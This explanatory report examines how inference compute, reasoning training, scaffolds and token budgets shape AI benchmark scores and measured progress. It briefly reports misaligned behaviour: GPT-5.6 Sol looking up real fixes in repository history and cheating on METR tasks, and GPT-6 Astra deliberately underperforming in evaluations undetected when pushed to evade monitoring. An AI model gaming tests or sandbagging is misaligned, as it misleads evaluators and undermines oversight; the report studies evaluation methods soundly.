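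Part of the rise in score with inference compute can also come from the model looking up the answer more often instead of working it out. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the repository's history could contain the real fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

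One proposed policy is to start every task at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if a check shows the first attempt failed. On the command-line tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest setting. The comparison favors the policy, which gets up to two attempts and uses the benchmark's own test to decide when to stop. Based on the sampling curve alone, a second attempt with a perfect checker would raise the score. The policy is sensible where tests exist, but the result doesn't show that low effort is better.

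### When the problem is too long

Long problems give a model more chances to make a mistake. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured the effect with simple tasks whose size they could control, such as adding a list of n numbers. They used five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The success rate fell about exponentially with n:

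success rate ≈ p∞ + (p0 − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

p0 is the success rate on the smallest problems and p∞ the rate that remains on very large ones, for example from guessing. ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how large a problem the model can handle. For addition it was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest.

If the model had a fixed chance of an error at every step, its accuracy would fall exponentially with the number of steps. Leaving p∞ aside, a ν of 26 corresponds to an error on about 3.7% of the numbers in the list, and a ν of 364 to about 0.27%. With 500 numbers, the largest model would get the total right about 25% of the time and the smallest almost never.

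Larger models make fewer mistakes, but with diminishing returns. On the addition task, the length of list a model could handle grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling the length takes about 2.7 times the parameters. The larger models used about as many tokens as the smaller ones to reach a correct answer.

Repeated sampling is a poor remedy because the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with problem length. If the fitted curve continued beyond the 500 numbers that Laber and colleagues tested, the largest model would need about four attempts per success at 500 numbers, 250 at 2,000 and nearly a million at 5,000. Correcting errors along the way helps far more. If the model corrected nine out of ten errors, its success rate at 500 numbers would rise from 25% to about 87%.

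This result is weak evidence about current systems because the models are distilled versions of an early reasoning model and did the sums without tools. A model with a calculator or a Python interpreter would get them right at almost any length. The exponential is more relevant to tasks with no such tool, where the rate of uncaught errors limits performance.

Longer tasks also make inference scaling harder to measure. A task that is twice as long takes a person about twice as much paid time, which is not a diminishing return. The forum post *distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* argues that AI costs also rise in proportion to task length at first, but that past some length, which depends on the model, each further gain takes a disproportionate amount of compute. By that account, inference scaling in the strict sense means using more tokens on the same task, and a model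 that uses ten times the tokens on a task ten times as long is only doing more work. Charts that plot task length against total cost mix the two.

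## How much of the faster progress since 2024 comes from post-training and inference

The best AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before, according to two measures. Epoch AI's combines many benchmarks, and METR's is based on how long people need for a task. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking are the obvious explanation, because developers began releasing reasoning models that year, but several other things changed at about the same time. The speed-up also begins at different times on the two measures.

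### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Each model gets one capability number, each benchmark gets a difficulty and a steepness, and a statistical fit chooses all of these numbers together so that they match the known scores as closely as possible:

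expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose two invented benchmarks each have a steepness of 0.2, with difficulties of 120 and 140. A model with a capability of 140 should score 98% on the easier benchmark and 50% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 150 should score nearly 100% on the easier one and 88% on the harder one. Only the harder benchmark clearly separates these two models, but the easier one still helps place older models on the same scale, so GPT-4 can be compared with a model from 2026 even if they have no benchmark in common.

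Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The index leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark results.

Epoch AI drew separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026. Each line includes only models that had the top score in their group when they came out (13 reasoning and 10 non-reasoning). The reasoning line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning line. It also starts with a jump of about 5 points over the non-reasoning line.

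The website Globaia lists the newest top score as 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Extending Epoch's reasoning line to mid-November gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 165 to 174. As of September, no model had beaten the 162 that Claude Fable 5 reached in June. The 174 may not be on quite the same scale as the earlier scores, because Epoch refits the index as results come in. Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's September data had it at 126.

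### METR's time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. It gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with the time a human needs. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

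A METR team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure and found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's fit to models released after 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158). At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold on the old trend.

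The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but leave the doubling time almost unchanged, because it would affect every model in the same way. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's hardest tasks went to its best human testers, which the public data can't rule out.

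There is no good single figure for the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, already had a time horizon of about 12 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the estimate depended heavily on how it treated cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

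*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's measure with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. One of those tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

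### When the speed-up began

An earlier Epoch AI analysis seems to show that reasoning models came too late to have caused the faster progress. Epoch fitted two straight lines to the top ECI scores up to December 2025, with the lines meeting at a date estimated from the data. In the best fit, the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for that date ends on 19 August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September.

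However, requiring the lines to meet biases the estimated date of the change. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump and then a steeper climb, joined lines can approximate the jump only by bending before it. Epoch's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. A joined fit could therefore put the change in early 2024 even if it actually came in September.

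The scores of the non-reasoning models are better evidence that something changed earlier. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by only 0.3 points in February 2024. Over the next 12 months, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points. The figure of 6 points a year is therefore an average of an almost flat year and a fast one. Reasoning models improved only about 30% faster than non-reasoning models did in the fast year. But one year is a short baseline, and GPT-4 may have been so far ahead of its time that the flat year is misleading too.

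METR's data fit the reasoning explanation better. Epoch finds that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The best horizon in its data rose from 8.6 minutes in November 2023 to 29.6 in October 2024, doubling every six and a half months, close to the old trend. It then doubled about every four months, reaching 289 minutes by November 2025. But the best model in October 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, while o1-preview reached only 22.2 minutes. The faster growth came with later reasoning models, after developers had increased RL compute.

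### Where the speed-up appears

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures by fitting each curve to earlier data and checking how well it predicted the following months. For the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models worked best overall, with a jump between them and the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't rule out a gradual speed-up. The three results are also not fully independent, since the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks.

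The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. In this test, models write machine-learning code with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on work under such tight limits. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

The forum post *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results into time horizons and finds that they doubled every 4.8 months over the whole period. Its figures look like a one-time gain at o1-preview. The horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later, doubling about every five months. Three months after that, o1-preview reached 6.2 hours. From there to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon doubled every six and a half months, no faster than before o1-preview. GPT-4's horizon could be anywhere from 4 to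 51 minutes, so the early rate is uncertain, but the jump at o1-preview is larger than the error bars.

All three measures with a clear speed-up rely mainly on programming, mathematics and other work that a program can check. This is some evidence that RL is a cause, because better base models alone should have helped about as much on tasks that RL can't easily target. It also means the speed-up may apply to fewer kinds of work than the headline figures suggest. *How to game the METR plot* notes that one important range of task lengths in METR's earlier set had only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning work, which developers train for directly.

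Tests on ordinary work give less impressive results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead the ECI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

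### What reasoning training added to the same model

Developers sometimes release reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model, and comparing the two removes differences in pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI in December 2024, and R1, built on the same base model, scored 139.7 a month later. Alibaba released Instruct and Thinking versions of its largest Qwen3 model on the same day in July 2025, and they scored 139.0 and 144.8. These gains of 6.6 and 5.8 points include the effect of longer answers.

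Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. If non-reasoning models had continued to improve by 6 points a year, the best score would have been about 144, or 19 points lower. At their 2024 pace, it would have been about 151, or 11 points lower. The one-time switch to reasoning, worth 6 points, would then explain between a third and a half of the difference. The rest must have come from continued improvements, such as more RL, longer thinking, better data or stronger base models.

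Both baselines are guesses about what would have happened without reasoning models. Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so its non-reasoning line stops there. Developers had also moved their main effort away from non-reasoning models. If those models had kept getting the same money and talent, they might have improved much faster than either baseline.

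Part of the faster progress may also be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that it came from RL compute catching up with pretraining compute. In that case, progress would end up less than a year ahead of the old long-term trend and then continue at the old rate. The November ECI score shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

By 2026, another possible cause of the faster progress was AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the size of this effect at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's estimate as progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Outsiders can't check the figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is roughly right,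 a steep trend in 2026 partly reflects faster research on every stage of training, so it is weaker evidence about the returns to post-training in particular.

### Larger tasks also take more compute

Larger tasks take more tokens, so rising inference bills alone don't show that progress comes from using more inference compute. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt separates the two effects by comparing a model's cost with what a person would cost for the same task. He counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from a higher cost relative to a person.

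Suppose that an expert costs $100 an hour, and that an old model can do one-hour tasks for $5. Here are two invented successors that can both do eight-hour tasks:

| Model | Longest task | Cost of a person | Cost of the model | Model's cost relative to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| Successor A | 8 hours | $800 | $40 | 5% |
| Successor B | 8 hours | $800 | $400 | 50% |

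Both successors have raised the time horizon eightfold, and both cost more per task than the old model. Successor A does longer tasks at the same cost per hour of human work. If its developer repeated the improvement, the next model would do a 64-hour task for $320, still 5% of the $6,400 a person would cost. Successor B uses ten times as much compute as A on the same task, so if its improvement were repeated, a 64-hour task would cost $32,000, five times the cost of a person. B's progress therefore has to stop soon unless compute gets cheaper, while A's can continue.

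Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was like A's. He thinks that with better models, cost stays proportional to task length up to longer tasks. Beyond that range, he thinks doubling the horizon might take roughly eight times the compute on work that is easy to check. He considers the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception, because developers probably used much more compute relative to human cost.

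This is a judgment, and the charts in the essay use made-up data. A commenter on the essay suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do. If METR's horizon and the cost of a task at that horizon both double every four months, the cost relative to a person stays the same. Falling token prices would make dollar costs understate the increase in compute, so the check should count tokens as well as dollars.

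Ord found, using fixed exam questions, that most of the reasoning gain comes from longer answers. This is inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense, but it doesn't show that METR's horizons grew for the same reason. Even if Greenblatt is right about 2025, it's still unclear whether better pretraining or better post-training made the models more efficient.

### Where developers put their compute

If larger training runs explained the faster progress, the models with the most training compute should have pulled ahead. Epoch's compute estimates and index scores show a much looser connection:

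| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 140 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |

GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 with about three times the compute, and 3 points higher than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of Grok 4's compute. The compute figures for closed models are rough, and GPT-5's could be off by a factor of three in either direction, but the pattern would be the same.

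Post-training explains only part of the gains in the table. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 by 7 points with a sixth of the compute, before any switch to long reasoning. Better data and pretraining methods probably explain much of that lead, along with ordinary post-training. R1 then added nearly 7 points with about 18% more compute, so roughly half of DeepSeek's total lead over GPT-4 came with the reasoning model.

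Epoch AI's estimates help explain why a developer would move compute out of pretraining, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Epoch estimates that, by late 2024, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, even though post-training started with about 100 times less. In Epoch's illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new post-training methods, the same performance takes $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving in pretraining is based on Epoch's estimate of how much reasoning training improved models such as o1.

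OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and compute for experiments on such a large model, while rivals were taking its customers. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. GPT-5 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5 about five months later, although its final training run very likely used less compute. Its development as a whole probably used more. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and some of that must have gone into finding better methods.

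xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, five weeks after Grok 4.5 and in the same family of models, but comparing the two does not isolate the effect of post-training because xAI also changed an earlier stage. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (xAI, 2026) describes a longer "supplemental training run" with model-generated reasoning data, engineering data and an improved optimizer, which gave the later fine-tuning and RL "a stronger foundation". The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (xAI, 2026) places this stage, which resembles Olmo 3's midtraining, between pretraining and post-training. It does not say whether the two models started from the same pretrained weights.

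At the same "high" effort setting, the newer model improved much more on some tests than on others:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 54.0% | 65.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 15.7% | 26.0% |
| APEX-Agents (professional tasks) | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| CursorBench (everyday coding) | 66.7% | 69.9% |
| APEX-SWE (software integration and diagnosis) | 53.6% | 56.4% |

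Grok 4.6 gained 2.3 points on the ECI, from 153.9 to 156.2, while the frontier trend would add 1.3 points in the same time. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. The result shows that a developer can improve a model substantially within weeks, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from RL, fine-tuning or the supplemental run.

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. More compute could mean a larger pretraining run, more RL or both.

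### A comparison that would separate the causes

To separate the causes, a developer would have to combine old and new base models with old and new post-training. These invented ECI scores are for four such models, all with the same token budget:

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 130 | 136 |
| New base model | 134 | 146 |

Replacing both the base model and the post-training raises the score by 16 points. The new base model alone adds 4 points, and the new post-training alone adds 6. The other 6 appear only when the developer uses both, so no percentage split between pretraining and post-training would be right. Public comparisons of successive models show only the old model's score of 130 and the new model's score of 146.

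Each of the four models should then run at several token budgets, from short answers to the longest that either recipe can use well. If the new post-training helps only at large budgets, the gain depends on generating longer answers every time. If it helps at every budget, the model uses a given amount of compute better. Testing on tasks of different lengths, with the cost of having a person do each one, would show whether the extra tokens go toward completing larger tasks or toward more work on the same ones.

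A developer would have to repeat this over at least three generations, because a one-time gain from learning to reason and a lasting increase in the rate of progress look the same across two. The tests should also include work that people have to grade, since RL may account for much less of the progress on such work. Developers of open models could run a small version now, but the faster progress since 2024 has been mostly in the largest models, and only the companies that train them have the old base models and training recipes.

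## Whether evaluations understate what a model can do

A model's benchmark score depends on the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, the token budget and the number of answers the model can submit. Different choices might have raised the score without any change to the weights. A score of 40% therefore means that the model can solve at least 40% of the tasks, and possibly more.

An evaluation score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if nothing has inflated it. A model that memorised some of the answers in training, or that got many guesses at each question, can score higher than it would in real use.

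### The AI Security Institute's experiment

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provide the broadest evidence on token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they tested 12 models on seven benchmarks, though not every model on every benchmark. The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six took TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, the hard part of HealthBench (medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, expert questions from many subjects). For the other two benchmarks, both on cybersecurity, the team reused earlier AISI runs with a partly different set of models.

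Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, or up to 100 million on the cybersecurity tasks. McFadyen and colleagues describe the main budgets as 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones, although the highest published limits for the two software tests were already more than half the size of these budgets. When a model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with the model's own summary to make room. The model could submit up to 999 answers to each task. To save compute, a second model ended the run after three equivalent submissions in a row.

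Every model had ten runs at each task. In five of them, the program replied to each submission only that it had saved the answer. In the other five, it told the model whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. (On HealthBench, it reported the number of points.)

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Tested limit | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Gain per tenfold increase |
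|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 | 12 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gains are averages over the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own scale. Where the usual limit is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. The last column divides the average gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

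McFadyen and colleagues conclude that extra tokens add little on the two software tests. For TerminalBench, this conclusion depends heavily on the starting token budget. The score rose 1.3 points between 7.3 and 10 million tokens, an increase of only 37% in tokens, which makes the rise nearly as steep as on FrontierMath. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the software tests by about 25%. Evaluations using these tests therefore understate performance a lot when their token budgets are near the bottom of the usual range, but only a little at the top.

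The FrontierMath figure is much less certain than the others. The experiment used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each one is worth over eight points, and the gain varied widely between models. The problems are also public, so newer models may have trained on some of them.

### Where the curves level off

McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's score as nearly flat if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it was rising at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's 71 short cybersecurity challenges were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HLE without feedback, five of the six models levelled off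 between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.

HealthBench was the exception, with every model's score levelling off within 16,000 tokens. Allowing several submissions still raised a pass-or-fail version of the score by 14 points over the first answer. Models made 90% of that gain within three submissions, and the answers are short, so the extra attempts probably fitted within the usual token limit. A token budget alone therefore doesn't define a test, because allowing more submissions can raise a score that has stopped improving with extra tokens.

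The curves keep rising partly because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled person would need. The tokens required grew as human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times the tokens. This supports the distinction Greenblatt drew for Redwood Research between thinking harder about a task and doing a larger one. It also means a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Models needed budgets above 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the short cybersecurity challenges. With a budget under 30 million, no model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

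The token budget can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimates that the best models succeed 80% of the time on cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million, the estimate rises to 14 hours, and the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper. However, the larger estimate probably relies on a small number of difficult tasks. AISI keeps the lower cap in some of its work because, without it, models succeed so often that a time horizon is impossible to calculate (quoted in METR, 2026).

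### Newer models and larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues separated the improvement between model generations into changes in the range of tasks a model can solve, how consistently it solves them and how many tokens it needs. They counted a task as within a model's range if at least two independent runs solved it. From the oldest model to the newest, the fitted share of tasks within range rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 25 on TerminalBench and 19 on HLE, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also solved the tasks within their range more consistently on every main benchmark except HealthBench.

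Token savings varied more across benchmarks. On tasks it could solve, the newest model needed about a third fewer output tokens than the oldest on TerminalBench and about half as many on HealthBench, but there was no clear saving on FrontierMath or HLE. Most of the progress therefore came from solving more tasks, many of which are solved only with a large budget.

AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra compute, so evaluations with a fixed budget will understate what models can do by a growing amount, but the evidence for this is mixed. Each tenfold increase in tokens raised scores clearly more for newer models on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the short cybersecurity challenges. On SWE-Bench Pro, HLE and HealthBench, the gain hardly depended on when the model came out.

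The best way to use a token budget also changes between model generations. Dividing the tokens from one long run among ten separate runs, scored by pass@10, raised the average score on HLE from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it raised the average by less than three points, and the three newest models did worse than with one long run. An evaluator who keeps using the method that worked best for older models may therefore underestimate newer ones.

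### Feedback that users don't have

Telling a model whether its answer is correct can raise its score without improving its reasoning. Suppose a model has narrowed a question to four answers, which have a 40%, 25%, 15% and 10% chance of being right. With one submission, it should get the question right 40% of the time. If the grader tells it when it is wrong, it can submit each answer in turn and succeed 90% of the time. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give the model this feedback, so they can only take its first choice.

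The largest effect of this kind was on HLE, where repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could solve by trying every option. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success.

Such feedback is realistic for programming, where tests can check the work, but few people who ask an expert-level question have an answer key.

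Even the runs without feedback are scored generously, because a run counts as a success if any submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A small pilot suggests that a second model can pick out the best submission often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks. The 8-point gain on HLE is therefore stronger evidence that the correct answer appears somewhere in a longer run than that a user would receive it.

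### How much the scaffold changes a score

McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, instead kept the model and questions the same and changed the scaffold. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that may require searching the web, reading files or running code. Five models attempted 139 of these questions three times each, with three scaffolds:

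- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools
- a design with separate calls to plan the work, do it and rate the result
- a design that writes a full plan first and then carries it out

The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the plan, act and rate design. This 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. Neither figure is fully reliable, because the fault mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds and may have affected some kinds of question more than others.

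ReAct also had a different web browser and no text editor, so part of the gap may come from tools. Starace turned off reasoning for every model, and scaffolds that impose a plan might help less when a model already plans in its chain of thought. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 4 to 6 points between scaffolds. The best of three noisy scores will nearly always beat the worst, so gaps that small are weak evidence of a real difference.

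On the harder questions, Opus gained more from a structured scaffold than Anthropic's smaller models did, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. The effect also varied by developer. The plan, act and rate design didn't clearly help the Google and OpenAI models, so an evaluator can't assume that a scaffold chosen for one company's model will suit another's.

Starace cites a similar result from Pimpale and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. But Starace also cites Ndzomga, who tested 33 scaffolds and found that models' scores changed while their ranking stayed roughly the same. A poor scaffold may therefore distort a ranking less than it distorts a judgment about whether a model has reached some level of ability.

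### Adding a safety margin

The GPT-4 results that Aschenbrenner used as evidence of unhobbling come from an early attempt to measure how much of a model's capability an evaluation might miss. METR (2024) ran GPT-4 on 195 tasks and measured the gains from OpenAI's post-training separately from those METR could add itself. With the same simple scaffold, OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the rate to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

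METR took this as tentative evidence that a competently post-trained model is hard to improve dramatically. The result is consistent with the larger gaps on GAIA, because METR measured how far it could improve on a reasonable scaffold, while Starace compared the best of three scaffolds with the worst. METR also tried two public scaffolds, which did noticeably worse than its own simplest one.

The experiment was meant to help evaluators choose a safety margin. A developer may keep improving a model between evaluations, and someone who steals the weights can fine-tune them. Evaluators can allow for this by adding the expected improvement to the measured score before comparing it with a danger threshold. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards at 50%, and a model scores 38%. Adding a margin of 8 points gives 46%, still below the threshold, but adding 25 points, the gain from OpenAI's post-training,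 gives 63%.

The right margin depends on what the evaluator has already tried and what others might do. The 8-point gain came from one team's work with limited access to a 2023 model. Six months later, o1 showed that reinforcement learning could add much more, so a margin based on scaffold improvements would have been too small for anyone who could retrain the weights.

In guidelines from the same time, METR (2024) recommended sorting a model's failures by how easily someone could fix them. If the model refused the task, or a bug cut off its instructions, evaluators should fix the problem and run the task again, or count the run as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical idea and efforts to help it had failed, they should count the run as a failure. The evaluators would then declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their margin was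 large enough. Another team could later test that declaration by trying to get a higher score. METR called the guidelines reasoned guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

A margin based on past improvements also assumes that the model performs as well as it can during the evaluation. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Giving the model more tokens would not correct a score lowered in this way.

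### The lag in academic papers

Published research can understate what AI can do because it tests old models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of these, they were able to compare the tested model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index with that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

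In the September revision of the audit, first published in May, the median paper was 10.45 points behind the frontier, or about nine months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap depends on when researchers ran their tests, which few reported. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may make the overall figure too high, or researchers who report dates may also tend to use newer models. The gap exists either way, but its typical size is uncertain.

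The index gap doesn't include the effect of weak settings, which is harder to measure because papers rarely report their settings. Only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models, and 2.2% of abstracts, disclosed whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Someone who reads that AI fails at a medical task may not learn that the test used a small model with no tools or reasoning. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the experiments, so the audit doesn't show whether any particular finding would change with a better model.

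### Plotting scores against compute

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Noam Brown of OpenAI argues that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. He wants evaluators to replace them with curves that show performance at different amounts of inference compute. He also proposes changing preparedness frameworks, AI companies' policies for dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic use with a lot of compute.

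METR agrees that one number is enough when the curve flattens at a reasonable cost, and that evaluators need another measure when it doesn't. Evaluators often draw the curve from one long run, noting when the model first reached each result, as McFadyen and colleagues did. But a model told it has only a million tokens might skip some checks and submit sooner. The result a million tokens into a run with a much larger budget could therefore understate what the model can do with a million tokens, and so exaggerate the benefit of extra compute. METR recommends telling models their budget and how they will be scored, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes.

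At the high end, the problem is cost. An evaluator has to spread its money over many tasks and repeated runs, while a user can spend everything on one task. Suppose an evaluator runs a model five times on each of 100 tasks at $100 per run, for a total of $50,000. A company or government that cares about a single task could spend the same $50,000 on that task, 500 times what the evaluator spent per run. If the success rate rises by 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, the evaluator's result is about 27 points too low for that user.

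Extending the curve beyond the tested budgets takes less compute, but it assumes that the trend continues. The curve might flatten just past the last measurement, or the model might start solving tasks that it never solved with less compute. Training runs can't show where the improvement stops if the model keeps improving at budgets larger than those it had in training, an ability Tillman calls compute extrapolation. AISI is working on forecasts from runs that use less compute and on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve new tasks.

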